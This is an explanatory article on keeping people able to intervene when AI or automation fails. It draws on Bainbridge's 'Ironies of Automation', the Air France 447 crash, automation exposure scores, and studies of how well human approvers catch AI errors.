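# Designing human-AI collaboration so that people can still intervene: approval, supervision and manual practice compared

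## Why people who supervise automation find it hard to step in

Human-AI collaboration is the division of a job between an AI system and the people who stay responsible for the result. Someone has to choose which decisions people make, which ones they only watch, and who may stop the machine. An automation risk score estimates how much of an occupation or task a machine could do, but it doesn't determine these choices. The people who remain usually have to step in when the system fails. To do that they need intervention capacity, which we define as the ability to notice that the AI has failed, judge what is wrong and correct it in time, with the authority to do so. Engineers and psychologists studied this duty long before current AI systems existed, mostly in cockpits and industrial plants, and repeatedly found that supervising a machine prepares people poorly for taking over from it.

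On 1 June 2009 the autopilot disconnected on an Air France Airbus A330 cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. Two copilots were at the controls and the captain was resting. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigators, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and in less than a minute the aircraft had left the range of conditions in which it can fly normally. It climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled, as the wings no longer gave enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection and could not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after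 the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

The original fault was small. The left-hand airspeed display was wrong for 29 seconds at first, and the engines and control surfaces responded to the crew throughout. BEA listed several causes, including the lack of a clear display telling the crew that the airspeed readings disagreed, so the crash does not clearly demonstrate any single theory. Another listed cause, which matters well beyond aviation, was that neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies the plane.

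### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this predicament in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), 26 years before the crash. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator must still check that the automatic system works and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it does not. These duties look undemanding on paper, but both depend on abilities that operators maintained only by doing the routine work that is now automated.

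The clearest obstacle is the loss of manual skill. An experienced operator moving a plant to a new output level makes few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly. A novice overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. The difference lies largely in judging how much to adjust and when, and that judgment fades without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore have become a novice again and discover this during a takeover, when something is usually already wrong with the plant and the job calls for more skill than usual. A rusty operator also has trouble telling whether swings in output come from a fault in the plant or from their own adjustments.

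Operators also lose their knowledge of the process. An operator who meets a fault that no procedure covers has to devise a strategy, which requires understanding how the plant responds. People build up this understanding by using it and seeing whether it worked, and they recall it readily only if they use it often. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would have no chance to acquire.

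Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs a mental picture of what the process is currently doing. This picture consists of predictions and decisions the operator has already worked out, and it takes time to form. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

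Bainbridge thought it no easier for the operator just to watch and call for help. She relied on Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, which showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the display, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Checking the computer's decisions is a more serious problem. The plant has a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. Good automatic control may even hide a fault by compensating for a drift until it is past correcting. Bainbridge concluded, as her last irony, that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human to step in, may need the greatest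 investment in training their operators.

Bainbridge's five-page paper argues from other people's studies rather than a new experiment, and some of those studies found benefits from automation. In one, manual control worked better when there was a single variable to manage, but the autopilot gave better results in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported more planning when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they were free to think about other things. So automation can help people a good deal while it is working, but Bainbridge's criticism is about what happens when it stops.

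In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this theory of chemical plants to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. They argue that extended use of agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them, though theirs is a position paper and they describe much of the evidence on agents as still emerging. In 1983, Bainbridge's operator watched a panel on which little happened, whereas a person overseeing an agent receives plans, intermediate actions and text faster than anyone can review them. Mackworth's half-hour limit on attention therefore doesn't apply directly to that job, but the difficulty of checking a machine that works faster than its checker does.

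### Four things that go wrong

Researchers distinguish the out-of-the-loop problem from automation bias. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been watching a system instead of doing the task take over slowly or poorly. For example, Mitchell and colleagues describe software developers who find it hard to fix even simple faults in code that an agent wrote for them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. On the Air France flight, the guidance bars on the pilot's display pointed nose-up while the stall warning was sounding, and BEA thought it likely that he followed the bars.

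Tedium alone can make attention decline during long monitoring, even in operators who do not trust the automation too much. Some plants require operators to keep a log so that they stay alert, but, as Bainbridge observed, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Finally, deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, as with the veteran whose corrections now make the plant oscillate. It differs from never having learned the skill. The Air France copilots had apparently never learned to hand-fly at cruising altitude, so a refresher course would have been the wrong remedy.

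A reviewer's approval of a bad output can look the same from outside whether they trusted the machine over the evidence, had stopped paying attention, or no longer knew enough to see the mistake. An organisation that cannot tell which of these happened will probably fix the wrong problem.

*Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human factors standard, states that a user's awareness of the system "cannot be sustained passively" and that users need meaningful tasks at any level of automation. It also forbids systems that rely so heavily on automation, or on skills that automation has degraded, that people can no longer recover from an emergency or operate the system manually.

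### Approving, supervising and practising

An organisation that wants people to remain able to intervene can give them different kinds of work. In a human-in-the-loop design, no output takes effect without a person's contribution, such as an approval. In a human-on-the-loop design, the system runs by default and a person can stop, change or override it. In rotated manual practice, people regularly do the work without the AI, on a schedule, to keep their skill.

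People often confuse being in the loop with being on the loop. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the metaphor with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If the output takes effect anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is a switch and is on the loop.

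Under their slightly stricter definitions, a person is in the loop if and only if no possible run of the process can effectively generate a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if and only if every default run (one in which nobody outside the process steps in) generates a decision, and in some possible run the person intervenes to prevent, modify or override the decision or the process. The word "effectively" accounts for sign-offs. Suppose an AI system drafts refunds for a shop. If a clerk has to click before any money moves, the clerk is in the loop, however bored they are, because an unsigned refund is only text on a screen. If the money moves at five o'clock unless the clerk objects, the clerk is on the loop.

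The same boundary appears in a much older classification. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale of automation, which Sheridan later developed with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. The levels range from a computer that offers no help to one that acts on its own and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves." At level 6 it goes ahead by itself unless the human objects within a set time. The scale treats the move from level 5 to level 6 as one step among others, but Baum and Laux object that it changes the kind of causal role the person has. The practical consequences support their objection, because an operator who has wandered off holds up the work at level 5 but lets every action go ahead at level 6.

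Supervision also differs in its timing. A live supervisor can intervene before a particular decision takes effect. Someone who reads the logs once a week can change only later decisions, and someone who sets limits in advance restricts what the system may decide. Baum and Laux classify batch review before release as live supervision with a delay. This fits poorly with their treatment of sign-offs, since a reviewer who must release the batch looks like a gate. It would help to know whether the batch can still go out when the reviewer is absent.

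The test applies to individual decisions, not whole jobs. For example, a driver is a gate for lane changes if the car makes none without the driver's confirmation, and a switch for the route if the car picks one unless the driver overrides it. Emergency braking is too quick for the driver to correct as it happens, so the driver can only influence it beforehand, by adjusting how sensitive the brakes are.

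Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee that the person is thinking. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop by definition, but Baum and Laux deny that this amounts to oversight, a term that carries its own requirements in European law. They think a well-prepared supervisor with a veto may protect people better than an approver who barely checks.

Many writers use the terms more loosely. Baum and Laux point out that computer scientists apply "human in the loop" both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. By the causal test, that manager is on the loop. Mitchell and colleagues use the phrase for people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. They trace it to separate traditions in aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the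 human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human's responses help to train the model. So knowing that a system "has a human in the loop" tells you very little unless you also know what happens when the human does nothing.

Rotated manual practice falls outside the distinction because there is no AI decision to approve or veto while people do the work themselves. An organisation can combine it with either of the other designs. Bainbridge suggested something similar, with operators taking hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator if that was unrealistic. Because unknown faults cannot be simulated, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Some operators may need little persuading to practise. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift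 to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

### What intervening requires

The ability to intervene depends on noticing a problem, judging it, acting in time and having the authority to act. A person who lacks only one of these can still fail, and the Air France crew had difficulty with all four.

Noticing means realising that something has gone wrong. The copilots noticed the first failure almost at once. The pilot flying announced that he had the controls, and eleven seconds after the disconnection his colleague said that they had lost the speeds. But neither man mentioned the stall warning, and BEA could not establish whether they failed to register it or heard it and did not believe it. In office work, an organisation can test noticing more directly with a seeded error, a known mistake placed in AI output to see whether the reviewer catches it.

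The aircraft's design made it even harder for the pilots to judge what was wrong and how to fix it. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wing's angle to the airflow as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning, while raising the nose stopped it. BEA found that the pilot flying apparently responded to the returning warning by pulling up at least twice.

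Whether a person can act in time depends on takeover time, the time from a failure or a request for help to effective human control. A takeover time of two minutes may be excellent in a warehouse but useless in an aircraft that leaves its safe range in under one. For Bainbridge, the right design depends on how quickly a failure unfolds. If the process can wait several minutes while the operator thinks, manual shutdown is adequate. If a failure unfolds within seconds, only a reliable automatic response is good enough, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For failures of intermediate speed, thoroughly drilled responses can give the operator some extra time. Requiring approval eases the time pressure because the output waits for the person, though a growing queue can restore it.

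A person has authority when they may intervene and everyone involved knows it. The captain went to rest without formally naming a deputy. The implied deputy was the pilot flying, who had 2,936 flying hours to his colleague's 6,547. After the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced pilot took the lead without anyone saying so. He asked the pilot flying several times to descend. BEA judged his corrections imprecise but sufficient to manage the situation in the short term. About a minute later he took over the controls, and the pilot flying took them back almost immediately without announcing it.

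## What automation risk scores measure and what a designer needs to know instead

An organisation planning to bring AI into a job can easily find a score for that job. Researchers have scored more than 900 US occupations, and economists, workforce planners and policymakers use the results (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026, *Who Counts as Exposed*). Some scores estimate how likely a machine is to take over an occupation. Others, called exposure scores, estimate how much of the work AI could speed up. Neither kind measures how well the people who remain can intervene.

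### How researchers build a score

Most scores start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Researchers usually rate whether a machine could do or help with each task, then combine the ratings into one figure for the occupation.

The most famous early estimate of automation risk, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), gave each of 702 whole occupations a probability of computerisation. Frey and Osborne, together with a group of machine-learning researchers, first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical classifier on those labels and nine O*NET variables, and used it to produce a probability for every occupation. According to the American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions from Artificial Intelligence*, anything above 70% counted as high risk and anything below 30% as low.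 About 47% of US employment fell into the high-risk group, a figure that depends on the 70 yes-or-no judgments used to train the classifier.

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, led by a team at OpenAI, rated individual tasks by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time they take without lowering quality. A task scored 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it needed additional software, and 0 otherwise. People and GPT-4 both rated the tasks. The team estimated that 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. In *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), Lund, Euyang and colleagues describe how policy research has kept using these 2023 ratings while AI has advanced. The ratings also measure only speed, and a worker who finishes a report in half the time with AI still has the job of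 writing reports.

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, add a rating for what a mistake would cost. They break 923 occupations down into 2,087 work activities, which are smaller units than tasks. Four language models rated each activity twice. The technical rating runs from 0, for work that current AI cannot complete on its own, to 3, for text or data work that a language model can do without other tools. The risk rating starts at 1 for an easily fixed typo. A 3 means losing a client or a little money, a 4 means legal action or a major safety incident, and a 5 means a death, a revoked licence or bankruptcy. A fixed rule then turns each pair of ratings into an automation index:

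| Technical rating | Risk 1 or 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

A task's score is the lowest index among its activities, because one step that AI cannot safely do keeps a person involved in the task. If four activities score 1.0 and a fifth scores 0, the task scores 0, even though the average is 0.8. The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the importance O*NET gives each task. A job with one task at 0.7 weighted 60% and another at 0.3 weighted 40% would score 0.54. Data scientists score highest, at about 0.71. Only 41 of the 923 occupations reach 0.6, and just over half fall below 0.3.

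Including risk makes the index a more realistic guide to where companies will hesitate, but the rule also discards information. A score of 0.3 can mean that AI does the work very well but a mistake could lead to a lawsuit, or that AI needs custom software to do the work and a mistake hardly matters. Gao and Huang describe the values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as heuristics that still need calibrating against insurance and settlement data. They tried two other sets of values, one more tolerant of risk and one less, and the ranking of occupations barely changed (rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.98). But all three versions use the same AI-generated ratings, so this check cannot detect errors in those ratings.

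Those ratings are open to dispute. Gao and Huang also asked 31 experts to rate a sample of 100 activities. On the 34 where the models disagreed most about risk, experts in fields such as law, ethics and management rated the risk 0.35 points higher than the models did. Gao and Huang kept the models' lower ratings, arguing that the rule already penalises risk and that raising them would penalise it twice. Because the rule rounds the average risk to a whole number, a small increase can change the score considerably. An activity with the top technical rating and an average risk of 3.25 rounds to risk 3 and scores 0.7. Adding 0.35 to the average rounds it to risk 4 and lowers the score to 0.3.

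The bigger problem for someone designing human oversight is how the index scores dangerous work. Any activity with a risk rating of 5 scores 0, however capable the AI. Yet autopilots fly airliners full of passengers, and driverless taxis operate in some cities. A score of 0 wouldn't help an airline decide how its pilots should work with the autopilot. At risk 4, Gao and Huang assume that AI assists while a person reviews its output and bears the liability, but their calculation doesn't include whether the reviewer can catch the AI's mistakes.

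Another approach is to look at what people already use AI for. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a measure it calls observed exposure. A task counts as covered if it is feasible according to the 2023 ratings and people use Claude for it at work often enough. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. Anthropic then averages the tasks, weighting each by its share of working time. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. Authorising drug refills, for example, is fully exposed in the 2023 ratings, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. Coverage may be low even for tasks AI can do, because people use another company's product or the law requires a human check.

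### How the forecasts fared

Frey and Osborne put the probability of computerisation at 97% or more for accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) reports that US employment in this group grew by 19% in the seven years after the paper's 2017 journal publication. It had doubled since 1990, while accounting software was spreading. The count appears to cover firms that sell these services, so it may miss bookkeepers who work directly for other businesses. Even so, nothing like the loss of half of all jobs has happened. In the paper's defence, it estimated what machines could do, and an occupation can lose tasks to software while employers hire more people for the rest. But that means the 47% cannot serve as a forecast of employment.

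An earlier attempt to predict which jobs would move abroad identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but Anthropic notes that most of them were still growing healthily a decade later.

Newer exposure scores do seem to carry some information about hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records and found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The changes were mainly in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting with it. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but were not leaving their old ones any faster.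 However, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026. These studies cover different groups and outcomes, so their findings may all be right.

A single automation risk score is not a good guide to a single occupation. Lund and colleagues discuss research by Morgan Frank and colleagues, who compared a decade of automation risk scores and found that they correlated weakly with one another, and sometimes negatively. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, although a combination of five did much better.

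A score also depends heavily on its builders' choices. The 2023 ratings give half credit to tasks that need extra software, and Mouchel and colleagues varied that credit. The number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 rose from 5.5 million with no credit to 74.1 million with full credit. More data would not settle which credit is right, because the choice depends on how much a speed-up should count today if it requires software that nobody has built yet.

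Scores also depend on the rater. In an experiment that Lund and colleagues describe, Yin and colleagues gave the 2023 rating instructions to three newer models, and the average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental with physical work. Automation often leaves people to supervise, so the scores are least stable for some of the jobs that most need careful design.

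### What a score leaves out

Exposure scores are still useful for comparing occupations across an economy, but less so for designing a single job. A government deciding where to offer retraining needs to compare hundreds of occupations on one scale, and it can tolerate large errors in any one score if it checks the results under different weightings.

A job's tasks may change when AI is introduced, and a risk score built from the old tasks describes the job before that change. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around the AI. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) addresses the employer's problem more directly by choosing the AI's role according to a task's risk and complexity, but two tasks of equal risk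 and complexity can still fail in quite different ways.

Suppose an estimator at a made-to-measure window company calculates prices from a surveyor's measurements, and a pricing clerk at a hotel group adjusts room rates throughout the day. Suppose also that AI can do either job if it has access to the right files and tools, which gives both a technical rating of 2, and that a typical mistake in either loses one customer or a little money, which gives both a risk rating of 3. Under Gao and Huang's rule, both jobs score 0.5.

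If the AI misreads a measurement, the quote still looks normal. It goes to the customer the next morning, and the mistake shows up weeks later, when the window doesn't fit. A person could catch it in fifteen minutes by comparing the quote with the survey, so it makes sense to hold each quote until the estimator approves it. The estimator then has to stay good at reading surveys, which may become difficult if the AI does all the estimating.

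The hotel's AI changes hundreds of prices an hour, and nobody could approve them all. But if it offers a £150 room for £1.50, an alarm can go off immediately, and the clerk needs only a minute to freeze prices. Letting the system run while a person supervises with a stop button is better here. Pressing the button takes little skill, so it matters less if the clerk gets out of practice.

Autor and Manyika (2025) argue in *A Better Way to Think About AI* that losing a skill does no harm if the automation works flawlessly, or if its failure doesn't create a real-time emergency that requires a person. Most new drivers, for instance, will never need to master a clutch. But where people are the last safeguard against catastrophe, someone has to make sure they gain and keep the expertise. This rule seems right for cockpits but too narrow for office work. The estimator has plenty of time to check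 a quote but still cannot find the mistake without knowing how to read the survey.

### Assessing a job failure by failure

A more useful assessment starts with a list of the ways the AI could plausibly fail in this job. Engineers have long done something similar for machines, called failure mode and effects analysis. Staff can build the list during a trial period by noting every correction they make, and experienced workers can add the mistakes that new colleagues tend to make. The list should also include the AI being unavailable, since people have to do the work themselves during a power cut, as they do after a bad output.

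For each failure, the organisation then records how visible it is, how long it takes to do harm, how long a person needs to deal with it, what skill that requires and how fast the skill fades. For the two invented jobs, part of the table might look like this:

| Failure | How visible it is | Time before harm | Time a person needs | Skill required | How fast the skill fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
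| Window quote uses a wrong measurement | Looks like a correct quote | Until it goes out the next morning | 15 minutes | Reading a survey | Over months |
| Quoting system goes down | Obvious at once | Two days, then customers go elsewhere | One hour per quote | Estimating unaided | Over months |
| Hotel room goes on sale for £1.50 | An alarm goes off | Three minutes | One minute | Freezing prices | Hardly at all |
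| Hotel rates drift 5% too low | Looks like normal trading | Losses build up daily | Half a day | Judging what a room should fetch | Over months |

The last row changes the plan for the hotel, because one job can need different protection against different failures. Nobody would think to press a stop button during a slow drift, so the hotel also needs someone who knows what a room should cost to compare its rates with outside evidence every week or so.

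The **visibility** entry should describe what the person would see on their actual screen on an ordinary day. An alarm that works in a demonstration may be one of forty during a busy shift. An alarm may also stop while it is still needed, as the Air France stall warning did while the aircraft was stalled.

A designer can rule out a design that relies on human intervention if the harm would occur before a person could take over. Suppose automated resellers buy up the £1.50 rooms within 10 seconds, and the clerk needs 15 seconds to take over. Even an alert, well-trained clerk would be too late to stop them. The hotel has to prevent the failure, for example by blocking any price below £80, or have the system automatically restore the previous day's prices when the alarm goes off.

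The designer could also make the AI wait. If every price cut of more than 30% has to go through the clerk, the resellers see the £1.50 room only if the clerk approves it. So the designer partly determines how much time there is before harm occurs.

Average takeover times can mislead. If clerks' takeovers average 8 seconds but one in ten takes 14, at least one in ten will miss a 10-second limit. The organisation should plan around its slower takeovers, including those by someone who was doing something else when the alarm sounded.

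The time a person needs also depends on how much there is to check. At 15 minutes each, 120 window quotes a day would take 30 hours, or about four full-time estimators. A design that depends on careful reading can't work unless people have those hours. This is already a problem at companies that use AI heavily. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced.

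The organisation should first find out whether its staff have the skill, and then how fast it fades. Anyone who never learned it, like the Air France copilots, needs training before practice can help.

How quickly a skill fades will usually be the least certain entry, since few employers have measured it. A range such as three to twelve months reflects that uncertainty better than a single figure. Testing staff to narrow the range is worthwhile if the short end would change the design.

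A designer can also avoid the takeover problem by automating less. Autor and Manyika describe the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows speed, direction and other flight data in the pilot's line of sight. Unlike an automatic landing system, it keeps the pilot flying, so there is no sudden handover if it fails. They report that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with the display than with automatic landing. Pilots may use the two systems in different conditions, so this isn't a controlled comparison. An automation score would be higher for the automatic lander because it does more of the work, but the score wouldn't measure how the display keeps the pilot in practice.

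Gao and Huang's risk scale can help set priorities, since a failure that could kill someone deserves attention before one that annoys a customer. No list will be complete, so it makes sense to add a row for a failure nobody foresaw, assume it will be hard to see, and ask who would know the work well enough to become suspicious.

No study has validated this procedure either. Its practical advantage over a score is that someone can check most of the table's entries. If the table lists one minute for the clerk to freeze prices, a surprise drill can show that it takes four.

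### The Bainbridge Framework

*The Bainbridge Framework* is an online tool that takes its name from the author of "Ironies of Automation" and is meant to turn an assessment directly into a design. The user rates a role or workflow from 1 to 5 on six questions:

- **Skill fragility:** how quickly and irreversibly does a person's competence erode once they stop doing the task?
- **Intervention readiness:** how able is a person to recognise a failure and take over?
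- **Tacit knowledge depth:** does useful oversight require having done the work oneself?
- **Anomaly exposure:** how often does genuinely new work arise that the AI cannot handle reliably?
- **Feedback integrity:** does the person still get enough information from the work to know when the AI is right, wrong or drifting?
- **Failure visibility:** is a wrong output obvious, or does it pass for a good one?

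The tool then recommends a "collaboration design" with a set of "design imperatives". According to its method note, these are meant to guide choices about roles, training, interfaces and oversight, and are more than simple risk scores.

These questions address what a designer needs to know much better than estimates of technical feasibility do. Several match columns in the table above, and the question about tacit knowledge is a valuable addition to them. An organisation that has only looked at exposure scores would probably learn something by discussing all six.

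However, the answers are still ratings of a whole role, so they lose much of the same information. At the hotel, the £1.50 room is an obvious failure and the slow drift is a hidden one. An assessor giving a single rating for failure visibility may settle on 3, which describes neither. The six questions also don't cover timing. A clerk could deserve an excellent rating for readiness and still need 15 seconds when only 10 are available. The questions also leave out the severity of the harm and the person's authority to intervene.

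Three of the scales are also easy to misread. The instructions define 1 as low and 5 as high, but the scale for failure visibility runs from "obvious" to "camouflaged", so a high rating means low visibility. The scales for intervention readiness and feedback integrity are also reversed. An assessor in a hurry could enter the opposite of what they mean and receive a recommendation suited to a different job.

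Nobody appears to have validated the framework. Its page reports no validation, and there seems to be no published study of whether two assessors would rate the same job alike, or whether people working under the recommended designs intervene any better. The method note relies on Bainbridge's 1983 paper, which gives good reasons to ask the framework's questions but does not contain or test a six-part scale. Gao and Huang's index also has weaknesses, but they published the conversion rule and compared some of the ratings with experts' judgments. For now, an organisation can reasonably use the framework's questions to start a discussion, but it has no evidence for trusting the resulting design.

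## Human in the loop: a person approves each output

An approver reads what the AI has produced and accepts it, changes it or sends it back. Because the output isn't used until the approver decides, an approver rarely faces a sudden takeover like the one the Air France crew failed to handle. Approvers usually fail instead by missing a mistake or misjudging it.

The drawback is that work moves only as fast as people can read. If the window company needs four estimators to check every quote but employs only two, either customers wait or the estimators read less carefully. A manager will notice the delay much more easily than the careless reading.

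The designer also decides whether the approver forms a judgement before or after seeing the AI's answer, receives outputs one at a time or in batches, and checks all of them or only the doubtful ones.

### When approval reduces errors

Suppose the AI gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. The approver corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also wrongly changes a share *f* of the outputs that were right. The final error rate is:

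*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the AI errors that the approver misses, and the second is the errors that the approver adds. For example, an approver might catch 60% of errors and spoil 2% of correct outputs. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, 2% of outputs go out with a missed error and 1.9% with a new one, so approval lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.9%. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the same approver misses errors in 0.4% of outputs and adds errors to almost 2%. Approval then raises the error rate from 1% to about 2.4%, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil.

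Approval reduces errors only when *e* is greater than *f*/(*c* + *f*), which for this approver is about 3.2%. An AI upgrade can therefore turn a useful approval step into a harmful one. With a very accurate AI, discouraging needless changes also helps more than catching more mistakes. At a 1% error rate, raising *c* from 60% to 90% lowers the final rate to 2.1%, while halving *f* lowers it to 1.4%.

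The formula assumes that *c* and *f* stay the same when *e* changes, but they probably don't. Someone who hasn't seen a mistake for weeks may well miss the next one, so an organisation should measure *c* at the error rate its approvers see in their normal work.

The formula also counts all errors equally, but some cost far more than others. At a 1% error rate, our approver prevents 6 errors in every 1,000 outputs and adds about 20. Approval is still worthwhile if a prevented error costs more than 3.3 times as much as an added one. If a wrongly measured window costs £800 to remake, and an estimator who doubts a correct quote orders a £50 second survey, approval saves £4,800 and wastes about £990 per 1,000 quotes, not counting the estimator's pay.

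### How often people catch the AI's errors

Few organisations know their own *c* and *f*, but experiments with deliberate mistakes give some idea of both. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted mammograms into standard diagnostic categories after seeing a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

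| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The last column applies the formula above to the reported results. It implies that inexperienced radiologists would have improved on the suggestions only if more than half of them had been wrong. The exact thresholds won't apply in a clinic, because the AI was simulated and choosing among several categories leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no decision. But very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as inexperienced ones, and still missed more than half of the errors.

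Human involvement can improve an AI's results on one task and worsen them on another, even when the AI is equally accurate on both. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone discuss an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so their involvement made the AI's answers worse. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

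Their meta-analysis, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, found the same pattern more widely. In more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the findings bear closely on approval. The differences below are in Hedges' g, a measure based on standard deviations:

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
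| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The losses came in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could have been due to chance.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, but newer evidence suggests that the loss persists. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, so the loss might have been disappearing. But in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people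 alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (−0.35).

Only 54 of those experiments also tested the AI alone, and removing eight outliers shrinks the loss to −0.20. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

The relevant comparison depends on whether the AI could be used without a person. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the hospital needs to know whether doctors do better with the AI than without it. On average, people do. If a company could run the AI without an approver, it should compare the AI and approver together with the AI alone. Where the AI is better than its approver, the average result counts against adding one, unless the errors that people catch are unusually serious.

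Giving the approver more information about the AI's answer does not reliably fix the problem. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations and giving people and the AI separate parts of a task were both associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory because those experiments may differ in other ways. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased AI answers sharply reduced the benefit to physicians, and that showing the AI's chain of reasoning didn't fix this.

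### Physicians and wrong advice

A randomised trial summarised by NEJM Clinician gave 44 physicians six fictitious cases and let them consult ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Although all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for people overseeing high-risk systems to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness did not fully protect these physicians.

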